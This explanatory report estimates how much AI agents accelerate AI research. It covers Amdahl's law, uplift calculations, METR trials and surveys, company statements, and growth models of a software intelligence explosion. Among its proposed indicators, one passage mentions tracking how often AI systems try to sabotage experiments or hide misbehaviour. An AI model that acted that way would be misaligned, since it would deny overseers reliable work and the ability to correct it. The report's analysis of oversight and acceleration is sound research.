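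The test also covers decisions inside a single session, where the next result shows fairly soon whether a step was good. Choosing a project for the next six months requires considering what other teams are doing, what the company needs and which results are likely to hold at a larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite other work in which AI systems were sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Ranking ideas this way is closer to choosing a project, but someone still has to come up with the ideas.

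Current evidence suggests that agents are still weakest at choosing what to work on. They have come closest to matching people on problems that a person had already framed. They did badly in METR's test of designing evaluations, which left much more of the framing to the models. The gap may be closing, however. One researcher OpenAI interviewed had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

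Anthropic argues that this weakness matters less than it seems. New ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and agents already do this well. Even if Claude never develops good research taste, each person could direct far more work than before. The speedup would then depend on how often agents have to wait for human decisions.

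## How much faster research becomes when AI does part of it

The faster agents get through their share of a research project, the more of the remaining time goes on work they can't speed up. Amdahl's law, which limited what a faster kernel could save in Gemini's training, applies to whole projects too. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the project becomes

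1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Suppose a project takes ten weeks and coding accounts for five of them. An agent that makes coding ten times faster cuts those five weeks to half a week. The other five weeks don't change, so the project takes 5.5 weeks and runs only 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the speed. To make the project five times faster, an agent working at ten times human speed would have to take over about 89% of it.

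### What people do with the time they save

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed mix of tasks, but researchers can change what they work on when coding gets faster. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. To get 1.8 times as much of both done, they would have to cut coding to under four hours a week and spend the rest on the other work.

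If AI makes coding ten times faster, a researcher who still spends 20 hours on it produces ten times as much code and no more of anything else. If the extra code is useless, research output doesn't rise at all, whereas Amdahl's law predicts a 1.8-fold increase. But extra code can sometimes replace thinking. A team that can quickly test twenty ideas doesn't have to work out in advance which one is best, so its output may rise by much more than a factor of 1.8.

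The elasticity of substitution, σ, expresses how easily one kind of work can replace another. For a researcher who divides the time as well as possible, Kwa gives the researcher uplift, meaning how many times more useful output the researcher produces with AI, as

U = (β g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time that coding took before AI, and g is how many times faster coding has become. When σ is 0, neither kind of work can replace the other, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. When σ is 1, it reduces to g^β. With β at one half and g at 10, the uplift is 1.8 for σ = 0, 2.3 for σ = 0.5, 3.2 for σ = 1 and 5.5 for σ = 2. The same tool could therefore make research less than twice as fast or more than five times as fast, depending on σ, which nobody has measured well for AI research.

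### From eight times the code to a research speed-up

In July 2026, Kwa avoided this problem by starting from the amount of code people produce, which already reflects how they have shifted their time. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and σ is 1, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

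Other values of σ barely change the answer. If σ is 0.5, researchers gain little from extra code, so they move time from coding to other work, which raises their output by a factor of 2.75. To write eight times as much code in the remaining hours, they would have to code 23 times faster. If σ is 2, they spend 83% of their time coding, so they need to code only 4.8 times faster, and their output rises by a factor of 2.91. The results are this close partly by luck, because the effect of σ nearly cancels out when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4.

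The eightfold figure is also evidence against a strict bottleneck. If σ were 0, researchers who divided their time sensibly would at most double the amount of code they write, because additional code would be useless without more planning and analysis.

The weak point is the assumption that people divide their time sensibly. Kwa accepts that they may write code because it's fun or convenient, and gives examples from METR, where staff have diagrammed all the dependencies between a project's tasks and redone all of a project's statistics for one sanity check.

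AI probably also speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa modelled this by assuming the speed-up on important code is only the cube root of the speed-up on the rest. If AI made routine scripts 27 times faster to write, it would make critical training code three times faster. The uplift then falls to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much of the old coding work was routine.

Another correction accounts for AI writing wordier code. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers worked both with and without AI, and their AI-assisted changes contained roughly 1.83 times as much code as their unassisted ones, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person by this ratio leaves a 4.4-fold increase, which gives an uplift of about 2. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than this. Code per person had already reached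 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and the models behind the later rise to eight times were not much wordier.

To account for the computing power that experiments need, Kwa used a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed-up of research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. AI assistance changes only the labour term, so a labour multiplier of 2.83 gives a research speed-up of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. The table applies the same exponent to the other estimates.

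| Assumption about the code | Researcher uplift | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| Important code gains less | 2.33 to 2.66 | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| Important code gains less, and AI code is wordier | 1.84 to 2.08 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Only 2.5 times as much real code | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The last row is based on an objection from Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR. Rush found a doubling of one researcher's output plausible but thought Kwa had inferred too much from a single measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's staff are producing closer to 2.5 times as much useful code as before.

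The estimate could also be too low. Kwa assumed that AI gives no help outside coding, and a speed-up of just 1.3 times on the other work would raise the figure from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central guess for the uplift was about 2.5. The 1.77 is best read as the result before any correction, with a plausible range from about 1.3 to a little under 2.

### Trials and surveys

A more direct method is to have people do some tasks with AI and some without, and compare the times. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 open-source developers, randomly choosing which tasks they could use AI for. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes the slowdown partly to their inexperience with AI. The models were also far weaker than current ones, so the trial is a poor guide to how much agents speed up work today. The 40-point gap between belief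 and measurement matters more than the slowdown, because many later estimates rely on people's own reports of how much AI helps them.

By the time of METR's follow-up, which covered late 2025, developers wanted to use AI so much that, according to Kwa, METR could no longer measure the gain with a randomised trial. Such a trial works only if people agree to do some tasks without AI. If they hold back the tasks on which AI would help most, the trial understates the gain. METR also expects trials to get more expensive, since the extra effort of working without AI keeps growing.

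Even in a perfectly run trial, developers would tend to pick tasks that AI helps them finish quickly. METR can't infer from a large speed-up on those tasks how much faster developers would finish the work they would have picked without AI.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said their tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. METR also asked three questions about how much AI increased the value of their work, such as how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. The median answers to those questions put the value at between 1.4 and 2 times what it would have been without AI.

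METR gives an example of how measured speed can rise much more than research output. Someone spends a tenth of the week using AI to make a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and works as before the rest of the time. The measured speedup is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9, even if the website adds almost nothing to the person's research.

The value figures are probably too high as well. Looking back, respondents estimated their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, around when the developers in METR's trial were working more slowly with AI than without it. The two groups were different people doing different work, but the contrast gives little reason to trust respondents' memory. METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect published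 work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

A gain of 1.4 to 2 times is still fairly close to Kwa's corrected estimate of about 2. Anthropic's researchers might well gain more than the average respondent because they use stronger models and more computing power.

### What the companies report about their overall pace

Anthropic's public estimates rose through 2026. In April, it wrote in its report on Claude Mythos Preview that the speed-up from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. In the public version of its August risk report, it described a significant speed-up of less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic expressed more uncertainty in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too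 low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that by early November Anthropic was telling potential investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

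The most thorough outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central measurement, which is a growth rate 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on an index combining many benchmarks.

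The estimate depends heavily on the choice of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Still, the finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

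Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some components. In November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports his remark along with the October report's finding that about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions.

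These statements describe different quantities.

| Statement | What it describes | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026: "well short of" a doubling | Overall pace of progress, counting only AI's contribution | A doubling of the pace because of AI |
| Google DeepMind, October 2026: no significant acceleration | AI research from start to finish | None given |
| METR on Anthropic, November 2026: about twice as fast | Capability on well-specified tasks | Anthropic's pace before October 2025 |
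| Kavukcuoglu, November 2026: a major factor | A cause of recent gains | None given |

Kavukcuoglu's remark is compatible with Google's report. Suppose each new advance takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, and AI makes researchers 1.5 times as productive. The company's progress multiplier would then be 1.5, because it would have slowed down badly without AI, but it would progress no faster than it did before. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant the faster release schedule, with four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

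METR's figure needs a similar conversion because it compares Anthropic's current pace with its past pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic now moves at 1.9 times its old pace and other causes explain a fifth of the increase, it would move at about 1.18 times its old pace without AI. The progress multiplier is then 1.9 divided by 1.18, or about 1.6. That falls within the range from Kwa's calculation, although the two estimates cover different periods.

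Cotra argues that researchers must be gaining far more than these overall figures suggest. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers discover better methods, and AI assistance speeds up only the discoveries. To double overall progress, it would have to make discovery perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to two to three times because the measurement is uncertain. If labour and experiments matter equally, the uplift to labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra guesses that sustaining it now takes a labour uplift of about ten times.

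Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. That looks like confirmation, but METR's trial is a warning against relying on such reports.

Cotra's model and Kwa's produce quite different estimates for the same researcher. In Cotra's, an uplift of 2.83 makes discoveries arrive 1.7 times as fast and raises overall progress by a factor of only about 1.3 to 1.5. Kwa's figure of 1.77 leaves out the step from faster discoveries to overall progress, so it may be too high as a multiplier on all AI progress. The uplift for Anthropic's researchers may also have grown a lot between the spring, which Kwa's figures cover, and METR's visit in the autumn.

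### Agents take the easy improvements first

All these calculations treat AI assistance as a multiplier on research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggest another way to think about agents that find improvements by themselves. They compare such an agent to a robot in an orchard. The robot picks low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, while people can reach every apple but pick more slowly. The share of apples still on the tree is

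λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H)

where λ is the share within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which that spending finds apples. Agents appear only in the left-hand term, so no amount of spending on them touches the high apples.

If a training method has 100 possible improvements left and people find 10% of what remains each year, they will find ten in the coming year. Suppose agents can find 40 of the 100, and do so quickly. People then find six of the other 60, so the year's total is 46, or 4.6 times as many. The next year, the agents find nothing because the remaining improvements are beyond their reach, and people find five or six, compared with the nine they would have found if the agents had never existed. The agents have made the method much better through a one-time jump, but people still find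 10% of the remaining improvements each year.

Running an agent twice isn't worth twice as much as running it once. Cunningham and Shetty loosely read the evidence as showing that, in March 2026, agents could contribute between a week and a month of professional work to a well-studied problem before they got stuck. A company should use agents until their next improvement costs as much as a person's, then switch to people until a better model arrives. If agents found improvements ten times as fast as people for the same money but could reach only 40% of them, the company would switch after the agents had found five-sixths of that 40%.

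Examples from 2026 fit this picture fairly well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend about two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, which together cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy said the changes were real but not groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, two AI contributions saved around 1% each, while a new optimiser that people invented saved 21%.

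The research group Epoch AI tested AI agents on a harder research problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the agents had to find a new training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

In August 2026, METR examined public records of seven long-running series of algorithm improvements, including chess software, data compression and the training contest, and found no clear acceleration in any of them. Discoveries of software vulnerabilities, however, had risen sharply. The widely used program cURL had 36 in the first half of 2026, compared with nine in all of 2025.

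The flat public record is hard to reconcile with a doubling at Anthropic. Companies may be keeping their best discoveries to themselves, as METR suggests, and their unreleased models are stronger than the ones outsiders can use. Anthropic also limits how much its public models help with developing frontier language models. Both findings could therefore be right, but outsiders can't test that while the companies keep their evidence confidential.

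Under this model, anyone who measures the pace in the weeks after a new release could mistake the jump for a lasting rate. METR's assessment is less prone to this error because it covers a full year and several generations of models. But the pace could fall back if releases slowed down or new models stopped improving.

Cunningham and Shetty's model also ignores the help that AI gives to people, and it assumes that a human discovery never creates new easy improvements for agents to find. In its assessment, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The sizes of past jumps don't by themselves show whether each generation of agents makes the next jump bigger.

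### Indicators that could settle more of this

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for companies, governments and independent groups to track. Some cover how much of the research AI does and how fast AI is improving. Others cover whether people can still oversee the work, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour, and how many faults are found later in work that AI produced. The table lists the measures most directly related to the pace of research, with one way each could mislead.

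| Indicator | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed for a fixed test score | Faster yearly falls mean faster progress in methods | Developers may tune models to the test |
| Researchers' time on each activity | Which work AI has taken over | Time spent doesn't show the value of the work |
| Uses of the company's computing power | A shift towards running models internally suggests that AI is doing more research | Companies may run more agents on low-value work |
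| Computing's share of research spending | A rising share suggests that AI is replacing labour | The share also rises when training runs get bigger |
| Number of researchers | A fall suggests automation | A company may keep hiring while AI does more |
| Actions AI may take without approval | How much work can proceed without waiting for people | A company may relax its rules before agents are reliable |

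Records of how researchers spend their time would help most with Kwa's calculation. If Anthropic's staff still spend about half their time coding, σ is close to 1. A much smaller share would mean that other work is the bottleneck, and a much larger share would mean that code is replacing other work. Chan and colleagues suggest automatic time-tracking software, which wouldn't rely on people's memories, but companies would have to deal with privacy concerns.

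Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare safety teams' gains from AI with those of teams that make models more capable. A company-wide average would hide any gap between the two.

Several of the measures are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report them to governments in confidence, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. Outside groups can already estimate the number of researchers and the uses of computing power from public sources.

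## When the speed-up feeds on itself

Faster research produces better AI sooner, and better AI can speed up research again. This continues only if each gain outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next one. If gains keep outweighing that difficulty, the result is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates through better software alone while the stock of chips stays fixed.

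### The growth equation

Most analyses of this question adapt a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, so that A doubles when researchers find a way to get the same performance from half the computation. Let E stand for the amount of research labour. The version that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* is

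dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work, twice as many make progress only 1.4 times as fast.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

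(1/A) dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same size, the growth rate halves every time quality doubles. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to keep the same rate of progress.

Full automation changes the equation because better software then adds to the workforce. If a company halves the computation that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research labour is then proportional to software quality, so E = kA for some constant k, and the growth rate becomes

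(1/A) dA/dt = c A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down, even though AI does all the research.

The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research effort as the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes software four times better, which quadruples the AI workforce. If r is 0.5, the same doubling makes software only 1.4 times better, and the workforce grows too little to sustain the pace of progress.

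The step from E to kA is easiest to defend when software needs less compute to run. Some advances make AI more capable instead, and Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers also rises in proportion to those gains, which they call potentially questionable.

### How many AI researchers the chips could run

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. They count 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day, which is about what agents produced on average in runs of up to eight hours on METR's RE-Bench problems. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of human researchers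 that frontier companies now employ.

The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including the part that serves customers. The token count could be too low, because a more capable agent may reason for much longer before each step.

A workforce of this size takes the growth equation far outside the conditions economists have tested it in. They developed it for a whole economy, where the number of researchers and their output grow by a few percent a year. According to the equation, going from 2,000 human researchers to 20 million AI ones would make progress 100 times faster overnight, even with λ at only 0.5. But as Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, no number of brilliant researchers could make unlimited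 progress in five minutes. They would have to wait for experiments, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the sudden jump out of their calculation of how fast progress would accelerate. They start from today's pace and let the feedback build from there.

### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked in 2025 whether AI progress would accelerate once AI had fully automated AI research. Their argument centred on r, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives their range for it as 1 to 4. Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing how quickly software had improved in several fields with how quickly research inputs had grown.

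Ho and Whitfill made newer estimates for three subfields of AI, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate was 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). The interval for reinforcement learning was 0.38 to 2.71. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning extend below 1, so the data for those two fields are compatible with progress that fades after full automation.

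Counting papers in one field misses ideas that come from another. The Transformer, for example, uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision. For software quality, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, not a year-by-year record. Computer chess has a much better record, because there are ratings of the programs' strength at each date. An earlier study by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for chess at 0.83, and Tadepalli calculates a range of 0.53 to 1.12 from its margin of error. The central estimate for the field with the best data is therefore below 1, although chess programs may have run out of easy improvements sooner than language models will.

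Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure that doesn't depend on papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold. If computing gets two-thirds of the weight, the company's research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. Efficiency therefore doubled slightly less often than research input did, which implies an r of about 0.96. Including academic research, which probably grew more slowly, would raise r. But allowing for the computing power that experiments need would cut all these estimates by about two-thirds, to below 1.

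### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues average across Ho and Whitfill's three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before.

For the length of the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly better software alone doubles the efficiency of training. To become ten times faster, progress has to go through log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Rounding up to nine, the total time is

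4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The 17 months begin when AI has fully automated AI research, not today.

Nine doublings make software 512 times better. At a steady 4.5 months each, they would take about 40 months, so the acceleration saves nearly two years of calendar time. Most of the saving comes near the end, as the doublings shorten from 4.5 months for the first to about two weeks for the ninth.

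If the doublings continued without limit, they would take 19 months in total, and software quality would become infinite. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) get the same 19 months from the continuous equation. They get 16.65 months if the 4.5 months describe the growth rate at the start instead of the length of the first doubling. On that reading, progress becomes ten times faster after about 15 months.

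Chan and colleagues treat the infinity as the point where the model breaks down. Physical limits must eventually push r below 1, and nobody knows how much software can improve before then. People have extrapolated this kind of curve too far before. In 1960, as Li and colleagues recount, three researchers fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population data and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

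The value of λ, 1.40, is a more immediate problem. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if each newcomer made everyone else more productive. Ho and Whitfill call an exponent above 1 unrealistic, and Tadepalli rules it out by assumption. Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio r is reasonably accurate even though the data can't determine λ and β separately.

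That hope may be justified, but the ratio determines only whether progress accelerates. How quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, which can be large or small for the same r. The first row of the table gives Chan and colleagues' values. The other rows are new calculations using their formula and the same first doubling of 4.5 months.

| λ | β | r | Time until progress is ten times faster | Time until software is 512 times better |
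|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 17 months | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 23 months | 21 months |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 32 months | 25 months |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | Never | 42 months |

Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged, and an explosion still happens, but progress takes about 32 months instead of 17 to reach ten times today's pace. The delay is shorter if what matters is how good the software has become, because a 512-fold improvement arrives only eight months later.

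The last row lowers λ to 1 and leaves β unchanged. This small correction removes the explosion. The test is harsher than the others because re-estimating λ from the same data would probably lower β too.

### More copies or more abilities

Chan and colleagues' equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak model can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because, by the same reasoning, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

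Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, with people doing the rest. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power produces on the tasks AI can do, so getting better at those tasks counts as efficiency. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, which means that doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing less of another.

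If AI gets cheaper but learns no new tasks, the tasks that only people can do limit how much research can grow. If AI can do half of the tasks, even an unlimited supply of AI labour would raise total research to only about six times what people could do alone. If AI can do 90%, the limit is more than 360 times.

If AI learns new tasks but needs just as much compute to run, the same chips have to cover more kinds of work, which leaves less AI labour for each. Total research can never exceed the combined labour of people and AI systems, and that total stays fixed while ideas get harder to find.

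An explosion therefore requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough:

Efficiency: r_E = λη/β > 1

Capability: r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

Here η is the percentage rise in efficiency and μ the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only people can do when the overall level of AI technology rises by 1%, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The smaller of r_E and r_C determines whether progress eventually accelerates and how strongly. Eth and Davidson assume full automation, but in Tadepalli's model some tasks are always left for people. Progress can still accelerate in this model if the share of those tasks shrinks quickly enough.

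Nobody can observe η, μ or β directly, but both ratios can be estimated from growth rates. To estimate the ratio for efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of AI efficiency, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86 a year. These are continuous rates, equivalent to about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold growth each year. The result is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

The capability estimate uses METR's time horizons. Tadepalli calculates from the distribution of METR's task lengths that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Software accounts for 46% of the growth in the horizon, and larger training runs account for the rest. These figures give capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

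The capability figure is probably the less reliable of the two. The calculation assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, but METR's results for GPT-5 varied widely among tasks of similar length. Some of the hardest parts of research, such as choosing between two projects, may also take a person very little time. If people still have to do those tasks, a longer horizon automates less of the research than Tadepalli's method suggests.

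Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In 37%, only AI capability improved fast enough, and in 7%, only efficiency did. Neither condition held in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because that figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

### Why the cost of running AI matters so much

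Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress ended in an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli combined four published estimates of that rate. The last column of the table shows what each estimate would imply on its own when divided by the growth rate of research staff.

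| What the estimate measures | Efficiency gain per year | Implied efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Computation to run open models at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Computation to train language models to a fixed performance | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Computation to train image classifiers to a fixed performance | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Language model improvements that help equally at every scale | 1.09 times | 0.10 |

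Three of the four estimates are above the threshold, but only the first measures the cost of running AI, which determines how many AI researchers a company can afford to run. That estimate comes from a small set of open models over about a year and a half, and its 90% interval is 1.5 to 6.8 times a year.

Falling prices suggest that the true rate could be much higher. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Better chips account for some of this, but if software accounted for all of a ninefold fall, efficiency returns would be about 2.6, far above the threshold.

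The growth of research input is uncertain too. Tadepalli counts only people, but companies also had more computing power each year. Cunningham and colleagues count both and assume that total research input triples annually. Under that assumption, Tadepalli's central estimate of efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to 0.84. The estimate is so close to 1 that a reasonable change in how one counts research input can move it from one side of 1 to the other.

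### How growing computing power may have inflated r

All the estimates of r come from years when companies were rapidly increasing the computing power they used to train models. Researchers usually calculate software progress as the improvement that the extra computing power doesn't explain. But some methods help much only in large training runs. The Transformer, for example, brings large gains at high levels of computation and fairly small ones at low levels. Attributing those gains entirely to research will overestimate what research can do once the supply of chips stops growing.

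Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two formulas. In the usual one, capability C is the product of algorithm quality A and training computation T:

C = A × T

In the other, an extreme case, better algorithms help only if there is enough computation to use them:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T both rise from 1 to 10. Capability rises from 1 to 100 under either formula, so past data would fit both equally well. If researchers then raise A to 100 while T stays at 10, capability rises to 1,000 under the first formula but stays at 100 under the second, however much the algorithms improve.

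There is some evidence that real progress has been closer to the second formula. One study that Tadepalli uses retrained older designs with and without individual innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700. The remaining factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale, and the very low figure in the table above comes from it. That figure is far below the range of about 1.5 to 7.5 times a year that Tadepalli used in the simulations. If it correctly describes progress with fixed chips, the 49% is much too high.

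Companies may have found methods that suit large training runs because those were the methods they looked for. Computing power was growing every year, so they had little reason to look for ways to get more out of small runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if the stock of chips were fixed, researchers or self-improving AI systems might develop different methods that use those chips better. Rapid self-improvement could then still be possible, but it would be hard to predict its speed from past data.

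Accounting for other omissions would raise the estimate of r. Most estimates cover only pretraining, leaving out later training and better tools, which have made models much more useful. Counting AI researchers may also understate what smarter ones contribute. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, gains in ability would add more to research than the equation allows. Tadepalli's model has a similar gap, because it would treat an AI with better research judgement than any person only as a more efficient worker at that task.

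Measuring research output by how intelligent AI is, rather than by how efficiently it uses computation, could also lower r. Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency.

The problem with growing computing power is the best documented of these biases, and it applies directly to a scenario with a fixed stock of chips. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 are therefore better read as showing that an explosion is possible than that it is likely.

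### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Everything so far concerns AI that does all or nearly all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough while people still do much of it. Their condition multiplies the strength of three links, and progress in AI capabilities becomes self-sustaining if the product exceeds 1:

(returns to research) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

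For the first link they use 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research input have both been roughly tripling each year. For the third they use about 6.5, the number of points a model gains on Epoch AI's general capability index when the natural logarithm of its training computation rises by 1. The second link would then have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which gives their threshold, mentioned earlier, of a 15% rise in research productivity for each point on the index.

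The estimate of 9% so far comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from a similar generation of models, which works out to about 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. This makes the product of the three links about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But the 9% is an average over the whole period, and each point may be worth more now than at the start.

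The result depends heavily on the rate of software progress, as Tadepalli's does. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of a tenfold yearly gain when later stages of training are included. The tenfold rate would lower the threshold in their formula from 15% to about 7%, which the loop would already have passed if the 9% figure is right. Another study found a 2.5-fold rate for large models, which would raise the threshold to about 18%.

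In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The paper is reasonable evidence that the loop was not yet self-sustaining in mid-2026, but it can't show how far away the threshold is.

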